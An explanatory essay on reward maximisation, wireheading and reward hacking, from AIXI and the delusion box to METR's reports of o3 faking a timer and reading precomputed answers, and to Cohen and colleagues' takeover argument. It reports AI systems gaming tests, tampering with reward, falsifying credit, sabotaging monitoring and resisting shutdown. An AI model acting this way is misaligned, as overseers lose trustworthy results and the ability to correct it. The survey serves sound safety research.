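Games suit the hypothesis because their rules settle most of the questions that the axioms raise. Players agree that a win is better than a draw and a draw better than a loss, so any two outcomes can be compared. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that the reward can be 1, 0 or −1, but questions whether rewards can express every meaningful goal. The result also comes at the end of the game, so the reward doesn't have to account for how one good experience affects the value of the next.

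Some rewards still depend on the circumstances. TD-Gammon counted a gammon as two points, which is correct when people play for money. In a match to seven points, a player who already has six gains nothing extra from a gammon. To account for this, the program would need the match score in its state, which adds only two small numbers. Enlarging the state this way is easy in games because the rules specify what the designer needs to record.

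A goal that is easy to write as a reward can be very hard to learn. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) discusses long video games such as Zelda, where a designer can simply reward the player for finishing. It argues that no known way of breaking a value function into parts solves a problem of that size, even with a perfect model of the game. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress and proposes abandoning reward functions. The hypothesis could be true even if this objection to rewards as a tool for learning and planning is right.

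The success of game programs is good evidence that maximising reward works when people already agree on the score. It is much weaker evidence about other goals, because researchers chose games partly for their undisputed results. *Reward is enough* also gives the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, which a person might judge by inspecting the kitchen from time to time. The robot's reward would then depend on what the inspector notices, unlike a Go program's reward, which depends on the stones on the board.

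## The ideal reward maximiser and the problem of wireheading

The agents of the 1990s usually learned one task each, and a designer decided what counted as a state. Marcus Hutter removed both restrictions in 2000. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he defined an agent, AIXI, that could in principle learn to earn reward in any environment a computer can simulate.

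Nobody can build AIXI, but its definition is exact enough to reason about mathematically. Several theorists have used it, or agents like it, to argue that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would take control of its reward signal instead of doing the task. They call this wireheading. The name recalls experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains.

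### AIXI in one line

In each cycle of Hutter's model, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Rewards can be rare, such as a single +1 or −1 at the end of a chess game. Hutter expected that people would eventually be part of the agent's environment, and he made the environment the source of reward because he wanted people to dictate what was good and bad.

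An agent that knew how its environment worked could calculate the best action from the Bellman equation. AIXI isn't given this information, so it considers every computer program that could be the environment. A program q remains a candidate if, given the agent's past actions, it would have produced everything the agent has seen. Each candidate has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Simple explanations count for more, but AIXI keeps every complicated one that still fits. Ray Solomonoff had used the same weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences.

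Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

a(k) = argmax over a(k) of Σ … max over a(m) of Σ [ r(k) + … + r(m) ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here k is the present cycle and m is the agent's last cycle. The final sum adds the weights of all the programs that fit both the past and one possible future. The brackets contain the total reward in that future. The other sums average over what the environment might send back in each cycle, and each "max" picks the agent's best action at that point, much as minimax alternates between the two players. "Argmax" means the action that gives the largest result.

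For example, suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs still fit its history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Going left earns 1 if the shorter program is correct, going right earns 10 if the longer one is, and each earns nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 8/9, or about 0.89, for going left and 10/9, or about 1.11, for going right, so AIXI goes right.

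AIXI does not need the Markov assumption, because it treats its entire history as the state. No state occurs twice, so a table of values would be useless. It also has perfect memory and unlimited computing power, and nothing in its environment can read or alter its internal workings.

AIXI is impossible to build because of the computing power it would need. To find which programs fit its history, it would have to run them all, and some would run forever without producing the next output. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but nobody could tell when they had settled. He also designed a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. With a maximum length of 100 bits, it would still have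 to run more than 10³⁰ programs in every cycle.

Hutter reports that a cruder approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance. He describes AIXI itself as more a definition than an algorithm. He considers it a mathematical "solution" to the problem of artificial intelligence, but accepts that some of the senses in which he has proved it optimal are weaker than he would like.

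### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, was an early example of a program that interfered with its own measure of success. It looked for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields such as mathematics, chip design and games. Each concept and heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which was supposed to reflect how useful it had been.

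Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. When he monitored it to find out why, he saw that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics could modify any of its code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

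Eurisko also won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and another in 1982. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), each player had to design a fleet within a budget of one trillion credits. In 1981 most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns, while Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, because he had regularly removed bad heuristics and rewarded good ones.

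Many of Eurisko's best ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. One rule said that a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect on fighting ability.

The fleet exploited the scoring rules as written, whereas H59 falsified the records that the scoring relied on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls these reward gaming and reward tampering, and treats both as reward hacking. It lists things an agent might tamper with, including the human feedback, the observations used to calculate the reward, the code that calculates it and the memory that stores the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that an agent could tamper by preventing its designers from updating the reward function.

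*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process and argues that it needs a different remedy from gaming. A designer can close a loophole by writing a better reward, but this doesn't help if the agent can change the measurement. Lenat's protected code was a remedy for wireheading, since it kept the program from changing part of its own evaluation.

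Eurisko created heuristics by varying existing ones, and a variant that raised its own Worth was likely to survive whatever else it did, so H59 did not need to understand or plan any of this. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the program had created. Eurisko happened to delete that one early, which solved the problem. The theoretical argument about wireheading concerns an agent that would tamper deliberately because it expected to gain.

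### The delusion box

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box*. Ring and Orseau formalised a similar argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses, which the agent can program to change any input before it arrives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

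A reward-maximising agent can program the box to deliver the highest possible reward, 1, in every cycle. Let P be the probability, in the agent's view, that it has such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it would get in that case without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would get full reward if there were no box. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

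P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent will use the box by the time P reaches 67% if honest work earns an average of 0.5, or 91% if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

They also considered three agents with other aims. The first gets credit only for reaching a goal, which it recognises from its observations, and the credit halves with each step of delay. If it could reach the goal in ten steps but fake the right observations in three, it would use the box once P exceeded 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%. The second tries to predict its own inputs, so it programs the box to produce predictable ones. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, has a reason to avoid constant use of the box, because the box hides the world it is trying to learn about.

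Hutter raised a possible objection in 2012 when he asked whether AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He answered "Likely no", because it would die and lose its long-term reward. He also cited Ring and Orseau, whose agent can get around this problem by replacing only the reward, so it can still see the world and reason about danger.

In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They studied a simple case in which the only possible replacement was a program that always made the same choice and got no reward. A reward maximiser's best policy was then the same as that of an agent whose only aim was to keep its code intact. Since the box already supplied the maximum reward, the agent could lose reward only by losing its code. This equivalence applies to agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau thought learning agents would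 behave similarly but did not prove it.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a collection of browser demonstrations, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent change its sensors. Once it does, every reward it receives is the largest number the program can safely use, about 10¹⁶. The demonstration illustrates the argument clearly, but it is weak evidence about other systems because the designer put the tile within the agent's reach and made its reward far larger than any other on the grid.

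### Agents that learn what to value

Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that changing the rewards would not solve the problem, because a reinforcement learner of this kind always has the same final goal, which is to receive reward. He proposed giving the agent several candidate utility functions and letting experience show which is likely to be right. The agent values a possible history h at

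Σ P(U | h) U(h)

where the sum runs over the candidate functions U, and P(U | h) is the probability of each one given what has happened in h.

Suppose a cleaning robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the right utility function counts clean floors and a 30% chance that it counts undamaged furniture. If vacuuming scores 10 on the first function and 6 on the second, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. If the robot instead feeds itself a picture of a clean room, the first function need not score anything, because the history it evaluates includes the robot's own actions and so it can account for the picture being fake. The goal-seeking agent with the delusion box lacked this protection because its utility depended only on its observations.

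This moves the difficulty to P(U | h), the rule for learning from evidence, which the designer still has to write. If that rule is wrong, the agent may gain by producing misleading evidence about what it should value.

Bill Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its inputs. An agent that cares about clean floors then gains nothing from a false picture of them if it knows the picture is false. This only works if the model is accurate. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail. For instance, if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

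### People in the reward loop

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, brought wireheading into mainstream machine learning as an especially difficult form of reward hacking. It described the problem as most concerning when a person provides the reward, because the system would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. It acknowledged that such problems might not arise in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that designers could perhaps correct them without much harm. But once an agent had found an easy source of high reward, it would have no reason to stop using it.

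One remedy it suggested was to make the reward function a learning agent too, because a learning system and its reward function are adversaries: the system benefits from any mistake in the reward. The reward agent would actively look for cases where the system scores well but a person would disapprove. This might catch more exploits than a fixed formula, provided the system could not tamper with that agent.

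### A test with one likely result

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered an agent that must learn from experience what earns reward. They argued that an advanced agent would probably hack its reward, although Hutter had thought ten years earlier that AIXI probably would not.

Suppose an inspector visits a cleaning robot every day and presses a button if the floor is clean. The button sends the robot a reward of 1. The robot could explain its past rewards by supposing either that a clean floor earns reward or that the signal from the button does. Since the inspector has pressed the button only when the floor was clean, both explanations fit all the data, and more days of ordinary cleaning would not help the robot choose between them.

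The robot can keep cleaning, which succeeds on 90% of days, or it can leave the floor dirty and tape down the button.

| Action | Daily reward if a clean floor earns it | Daily reward if the signal earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tape down the button | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability the robot gives to the signal explanation. If it had to choose once and for all, it would tape down the button only if p was above 0.9. But it can also try the tape for one day and return to cleaning if the reward does not arrive. Over 100 days, cleaning throughout is worth 90. The one-day test is worth 100 if the signal explanation is right and 99 × 0.9 = 89.1 if it is wrong. The test is therefore worthwhile if

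100p + 89.1(1 − p) > 90

which is true when p is above about 8%. Over 1,000 days, it is true when p is above about 0.9%.

If the tape works, the robot receives a 1 with a dirty floor, which contradicts the idea that a clean floor earns reward. Nothing it receives can contradict the broadest signal explanation, that the reward is whatever number arrives. This is the "fundamental ambiguity" that Cohen and colleagues describe. When people send a reward because they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

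### The premises and the objections

The argument assumes that the agent will think of the signal explanation, which a simple learner may have no way of representing. This objection is weaker for an advanced agent, which Cohen and his colleagues assume can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can, since anyone who watched the inspector for a few days could think of the signal explanation.

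They also assume that the agent does not start with a strong bias toward the task explanation. In AIXI's terms, suppose each explanation corresponds to one program. If the signal program were six bits longer than the task program, p would be 1/65, or about 1.5%, and the robot with 1,000 days ahead of it would still run the test. At seven bits, p would be about 0.8% and the robot would just clean. A designer could in principle build in a much larger bias, but would need a way to describe the task to the agent without relying on the reward signal.

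The agent must also plan ahead and choose actions for the reward it expects from them. If it considers only one day at a time, p has to be above 0.9 before the tape is worth trying. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, which they call myopia, as a possible remedy, but a myopic agent is poorly suited to tasks whose rewards take a long time to arrive. A more basic objection is that training may not produce an agent that pursues reward at all. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this question and a comparison with evolution.

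The robot's decision also depends on how much reward it would lose if the test failed, which in the example is 0.9 of a day's reward. If the inspector would switch it off for good as soon as anyone found the tape, tampering would earn about 1 instead of 90. The robot would then leave the button alone unless it thought it had about a 90% chance of hiding the tape or preventing the shutdown.

Cohen and colleagues therefore need two further assumptions: that some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward, and that an advanced agent would succeed against people who tried to stop it. A summary in Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the first assumption fails for systems with a restricted set of actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions available. It also says that such an agent would be as hard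 for people to beat as AlphaGo is at Go. That comparison is questionable because Go players have equal resources, while the people who build an agent can decide what it can do and prepare before it starts, though they lose this advantage if they give it broad access to the world.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. They reasoned that even after an agent gained control of its reward, someone might remove the tape or cut the power, so the agent would keep using resources to make this less likely.

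This last step is less certain than the case for tampering. Suppose the agent thinks its reward is already 99.9% secure. Attacking people would be a bad choice if the attack had a 1% chance of failing and leaving it with nothing. The conclusion holds only if people seriously threaten the agent's reward but would not be a serious threat to the agent in a conflict. That combination is possible for a much more capable agent, but calling the agent "advanced" does not establish it.

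Cohen and colleagues discuss four approaches besides myopia and explain their concerns about each. One is imitation learning, in which the agent copies people instead of maximising reward. Another is quantilisation, in which it picks at random from the better actions a person might take instead of searching for the best one. The other two are inverse reinforcement learning and risk aversion. A risk-averse robot that judged each plan by its worst possible result would keep cleaning in the example, because cleaning is worth 90 either way and the test could leave it with 89.1.

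### Why TD-Gammon could not wirehead

TD-Gammon received its reward from code that checked the result of each game. Its only actions were legal backgammon moves, and no move could change that code or the number it gave for each result. The program could therefore get the reward for a normal win only by winning a normal game.

The cleaning robot's two explanations would also fit TD-Gammon's training. The program's reward could have come from winning or from the signal that reported a win. But it had no equivalent of the tape to try, and each move had the same value under both explanations, so it would have played the same way under either one. TD-Gammon had no model of the computer it ran on and could not have formed either explanation. A more intelligent player with the same moves would still have had no way to tamper with the signal, unless some sequence of legal moves triggered a bug in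 the scoring code.

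## Does training by reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

The argument that an advanced agent would tape down its reward button assumes that the agent chooses actions for the reward it expects. Training by reward adjusts a neural network's weights until its behaviour scores well, but doesn't directly make it such an agent. The network may score well for many different reasons, and Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that wanting reward is an unlikely one.

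Turner's test for whether an agent seeks reward is whether it would choose reward over completing its task. Suppose a designer trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin. The robot is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers an empty bin with reward to rubbish in the bin without reward. Turner claimed that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns. Developers have used one of these methods, PPO, to train language models.

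### A bin and a button

Suppose the robot can either bin a piece of rubbish or press the button that sends its reward. Its policy stores a preference h for each action and chooses the action with a probability proportional to e^h. With preferences of 2.2 for the bin and 0 for the button, it uses the bin 90% of the time. After each action, the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, makes these changes:

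chosen action: h ← h + αr(1 − π)

other action: h ← h − αr(1 − π)

Here r is the reward and π is the probability of the chosen action before the update. If α is 0.5 and the robot earns 1 for binning, each preference moves by 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05. The preferences become 2.25 and −0.05, and the probability of binning rises to 91%.

The reward only sets the size of the change to the policy. It is not an input to the policy, and the robot does not need to predict it. If the designer disconnects the reward after training, the robot will go on binning rubbish. The update has also made pressing the button less likely, even if the button would have given more reward.

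But if the robot happens to press the button and this gives a reward of 10, each preference moves by 0.5 × 10 × 0.9 = 4.5, and the probability of binning falls to about 0.1%. Turner accepts that this could happen, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. He expects that by then the agent will care about something like tidiness, and will see that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that doesn't.

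For the same reason, he gives little weight to the proofs that methods such as Q-learning find the policy with the highest return. The proofs hold only if the agent tries every action in every state, which would soon destroy an agent in the real world.

MENACE fits Turner's account completely, because winning added beads to its matchboxes and the machine never predicted reward. TD-Gammon fits less well, because it chose every move by predicting the result of the game, although it did not predict the reward signal itself.

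### Replies to Turner

One reply is that textbooks are describing the aim of the algorithm when they say that an agent maximises reward. In the example, the robot presses the button a tenth of the time, so the average change in the button's preference is

0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.05 = +0.405

Most individual updates favour the bin, but the average update favours the button, because the method increases expected reward, which is why researchers chose it. This is compatible with Turner's main point, since a network need not have the same aim as the procedure that trained it. Turner answers that many experts had believed the stronger claim, including himself during his doctorate on reinforcement learning.

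Turner agrees that AIXI would pursue reward, since it plans for reward by definition. He doesn't extend this to every program that searches ahead. For instance, a program that scores positions with a learned evaluation function searches for high evaluations, which may differ from high rewards.

The most serious reply is that training keeps whatever scores well, and a network that works out what earns reward can score well on almost any task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that generalises well across training. It describes some related goals as at least as plausible, such as having each individual action reinforced, or being deployed regardless of reward.

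Turner responds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making them care about genes. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours a network that heads for red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

This answer is weaker when the training tasks vary. Reward goes with red objects in one task and with passing a test in another, but it is common to all the tasks. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that the tasks in a broad set might all reinforce thinking about reward. He has since withdrawn another of his arguments, that a network early in training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models learn from text before training by reward begins, so they already have the concept of reward by then.

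### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on a reward that came from people's judgements. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to assign rewards that fitted these choices, using the formula

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

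where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. If the person chooses the second, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm meanwhile trains the agent on the predicted rewards.

People taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by making about 900 comparisons between its attempts. It is hard to write a reward for backflips by hand, but these people, like Barto's film critic, only had to recognise a better attempt.

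But the reward model learns what looks good to the judge. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned instead to hover in front of it, which fooled the person watching. Rogero (2026) recalls this case in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, identifies another source of error in reward functions, which often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a judge who favours clips in which the claw is near the ball may teach the agent to value nearness for its own sake.

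Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. Suppose the true reward counts clean floors and clean shelves, while the substitute counts only clean floors. If a robot switches from cleaning 5 floors and 5 shelves to cleaning 6 floors and no shelves, the substitute reward rises from 5 to 6 but the true reward falls from 10 to 6. The substitute is therefore hackable, even though the true reward also counts everything it counts.

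None of this requires an agent that wants reward. The claw had no concept of a reward or of a person watching. Some of its movements happened to score well, and training made them more common, as it had with Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

### The coin and the red partner

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

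This result is weak evidence that agents do not seek reward, though it is sometimes cited for that claim. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so an agent that sought reward could have made the same mistake about where reward came from.

An experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, from the same year, is more informative. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it learned to do this by following an expert partner. After training, they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following even though it could observe its negative rewards. An agent that sought reward should have stopped, if it could interpret the signal. This agent had never needed to use the signal in training, because following had always worked. The result supports Turner's view, but only for a fairly simple network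 that had no information about how it was trained.

### Language models that game their tests

Language models contain a great deal of information about how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by reward, which may come from a reward model like Christiano's or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Either source is often called the grader.

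Some of the resulting faults closely resemble the claw's. In 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. According to Rogero, a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes behaviour that is harder to explain as an accident. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, tested OpenAI's o3 model on programming tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 skipped the calculation and searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so its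 program appeared to take almost no time.

Across one large set of tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a second set, and o3 hacked in every run of one task in that set. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second set, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. These rates may be too low, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other found.

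METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR also added instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. The figures, which Rogero reproduces, are the share of runs in which o3 planned to hack.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
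| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With only 20 runs each, the differences between the rows could be chance, but none of the instructions stopped most of the hacking. Ignorance of what the user wanted is therefore a poor explanation, at least for this task. o3 may instead have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome. The Alzheimer's instruction counts against this, but METR admits that the scenario was contrived and that o3 may not have believed it. People who attempted METR's tasks for money also had a reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

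METR notes in a footnote that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so its behaviour is evidence of what it had learned in training. The behaviour fits Turner's account well, since a strategy that training has strengthened will continue without reward, as the robot continues to use its bin. But a model that seeks reward could also behave this way if it mistook the test for training.

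A year later, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found the highest cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. It is less clear whether better models cheat more in general. Rogero cites one study in which better models cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models, a second with the same finding, except among Anthropic's Claude models, and a third that found the opposite.

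In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on the test. METR's investigation, published that August, concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Trying to understand the scorer is closer to seeking reward than stealing the answers would be, but the models could also have wanted to know what the task required.

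Turner regards most of this behaviour as gaming the specification, which his essay was not about. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended solution to the task, but it need not be seeking reward. A better test is whether a model will change the reward itself. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a test in 2024. They trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, first in easily discovered ways, such as flattering the user, and then in more sophisticated ones. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. The models altered it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this result as support for his view, though the models may rarely have noticed that they could alter the code.

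### From hacking to sabotage

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model that it had fine-tuned on invented documents and then trained in real coding environments from its own production work. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased the model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

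Anthropic's most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model could still earn reward by hacking, but it was now following instructions, and the other misbehaviour became less common. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research has found gaps in the remedy. The result is still hard to explain if a model simply adopts its reward as a goal, because the same hacks can earn the same rewards and leave the model with different habits. Turner's account explains this more easily, because in it the effect of a reward depends on the model's reasoning when the reward arrives.

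*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a different outcome for a model trained by reinforcement learning without such documents. The model learned hacks that suited particular situations and sometimes found new ones elsewhere, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. It generalised very little beyond seeking success or reward when that was fairly easy. The documents in Anthropic's study may therefore have contributed to the spread of misbehaviour, though the two models and their training also differed in other ways. This kind of spread doesn't require reward, since in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour by supervised training on examples of insecure code.

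### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of reward-seeking so far. The paper, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers' intentions, so the researchers made the grader's rewards conflict with those intentions.

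Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described the grader's preferences as facts. The documents did not show any AI system acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise this as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

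For each comparison they made two copies of a model. In one experiment, the first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred loops. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the rates were 90% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 60 points in the grader's favour. The documents must also mention the users' opposite preference, because otherwise a helpful model might assume that users wanted comprehensions too.

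The researchers applied the method to four stages of a capability-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

They then tested the model on a task where honesty conflicted with finishing the work. The model needed a restricted tool to complete some code, but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

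| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the documents, the late model broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. The largest change therefore came when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. This is very close to Turner's test, in which a reward optimiser gives up the task to get the reward. A second evaluation, about falsifying safety reports, showed a similar pattern.

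The later model might have absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none accounted for the change. The small gaps between the other parties support their conclusion somewhat but don't settle it, because better absorption would make little difference if the model initially had no preference between users and leadership. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs.

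The same method gives some evidence of how hacking and reward-seeking are related. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the gpt-oss model had apparently learned something more general than that trick. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues stress in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that neither behaviour implies the other. A model may have a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without thinking about its grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects the grader to reward that.

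Evidence also comes from inside a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to counteract that representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, whereas Turner's robot needed no such representation.

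These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained model will have no use for the concept of reward. They don't show whether the model values reward for its own sake, because it might instead please its grader to avoid further changes to its goals, and the method does not distinguish between these motives. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that both reliably chooses reward over the task in many different settings and tries to influence the reward signal. Højmark's results do not refute this prediction, because the models did not have to tamper with anything.

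### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system that learns from people's judgements of its answers cannot easily discover ideas that the judges fail to appreciate. They propose that it instead act in the world over long periods and learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of its actions. A person can still supply such a reward, for example by eating a cake and saying how it tasted instead of judging the recipe.

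The user would choose the goal and a neural network would turn it into a reward. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The combination would then change over time depending on how satisfied the user was. Silver and Sutton accept that autonomous agents carry risks, but they think this adjustment could correct a badly chosen reward before it did great harm. They give the example of a system making paperclips, whose reward could change when people became concerned.

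Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, replied that the proposal leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved. An agent that maximises a reward based on people's approval has a reason to deceive them or to control how they respond. This objection is strongest if training produces an agent that seeks reward. If Turner is right, the agent may come to value something else that coincided with approval in training, but Silver and Sutton give no way to ensure that it values the right thing.

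Marklund and his colleagues' point about means and ends applies here too, because steps and hours of sleep are means to health. An agent that maximised steps could exhaust its user, and one that maximised sleep could keep the user in bed. The user might notice and complain, which is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind.

A measurement that looks right is harder to correct. The running time of o3's graphics program was a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, because it came from a clock rather than someone's opinion of the code, but o3 got a good time by interfering with the timing. Silver and Sutton also expect the slowness of the physical world to limit how fast agents improve, since a drug's long-term effects take years to measure. Programming has no such delay, so a model can try thousands of ways to pass a test in the time a patient takes to finish one course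 of treatment.
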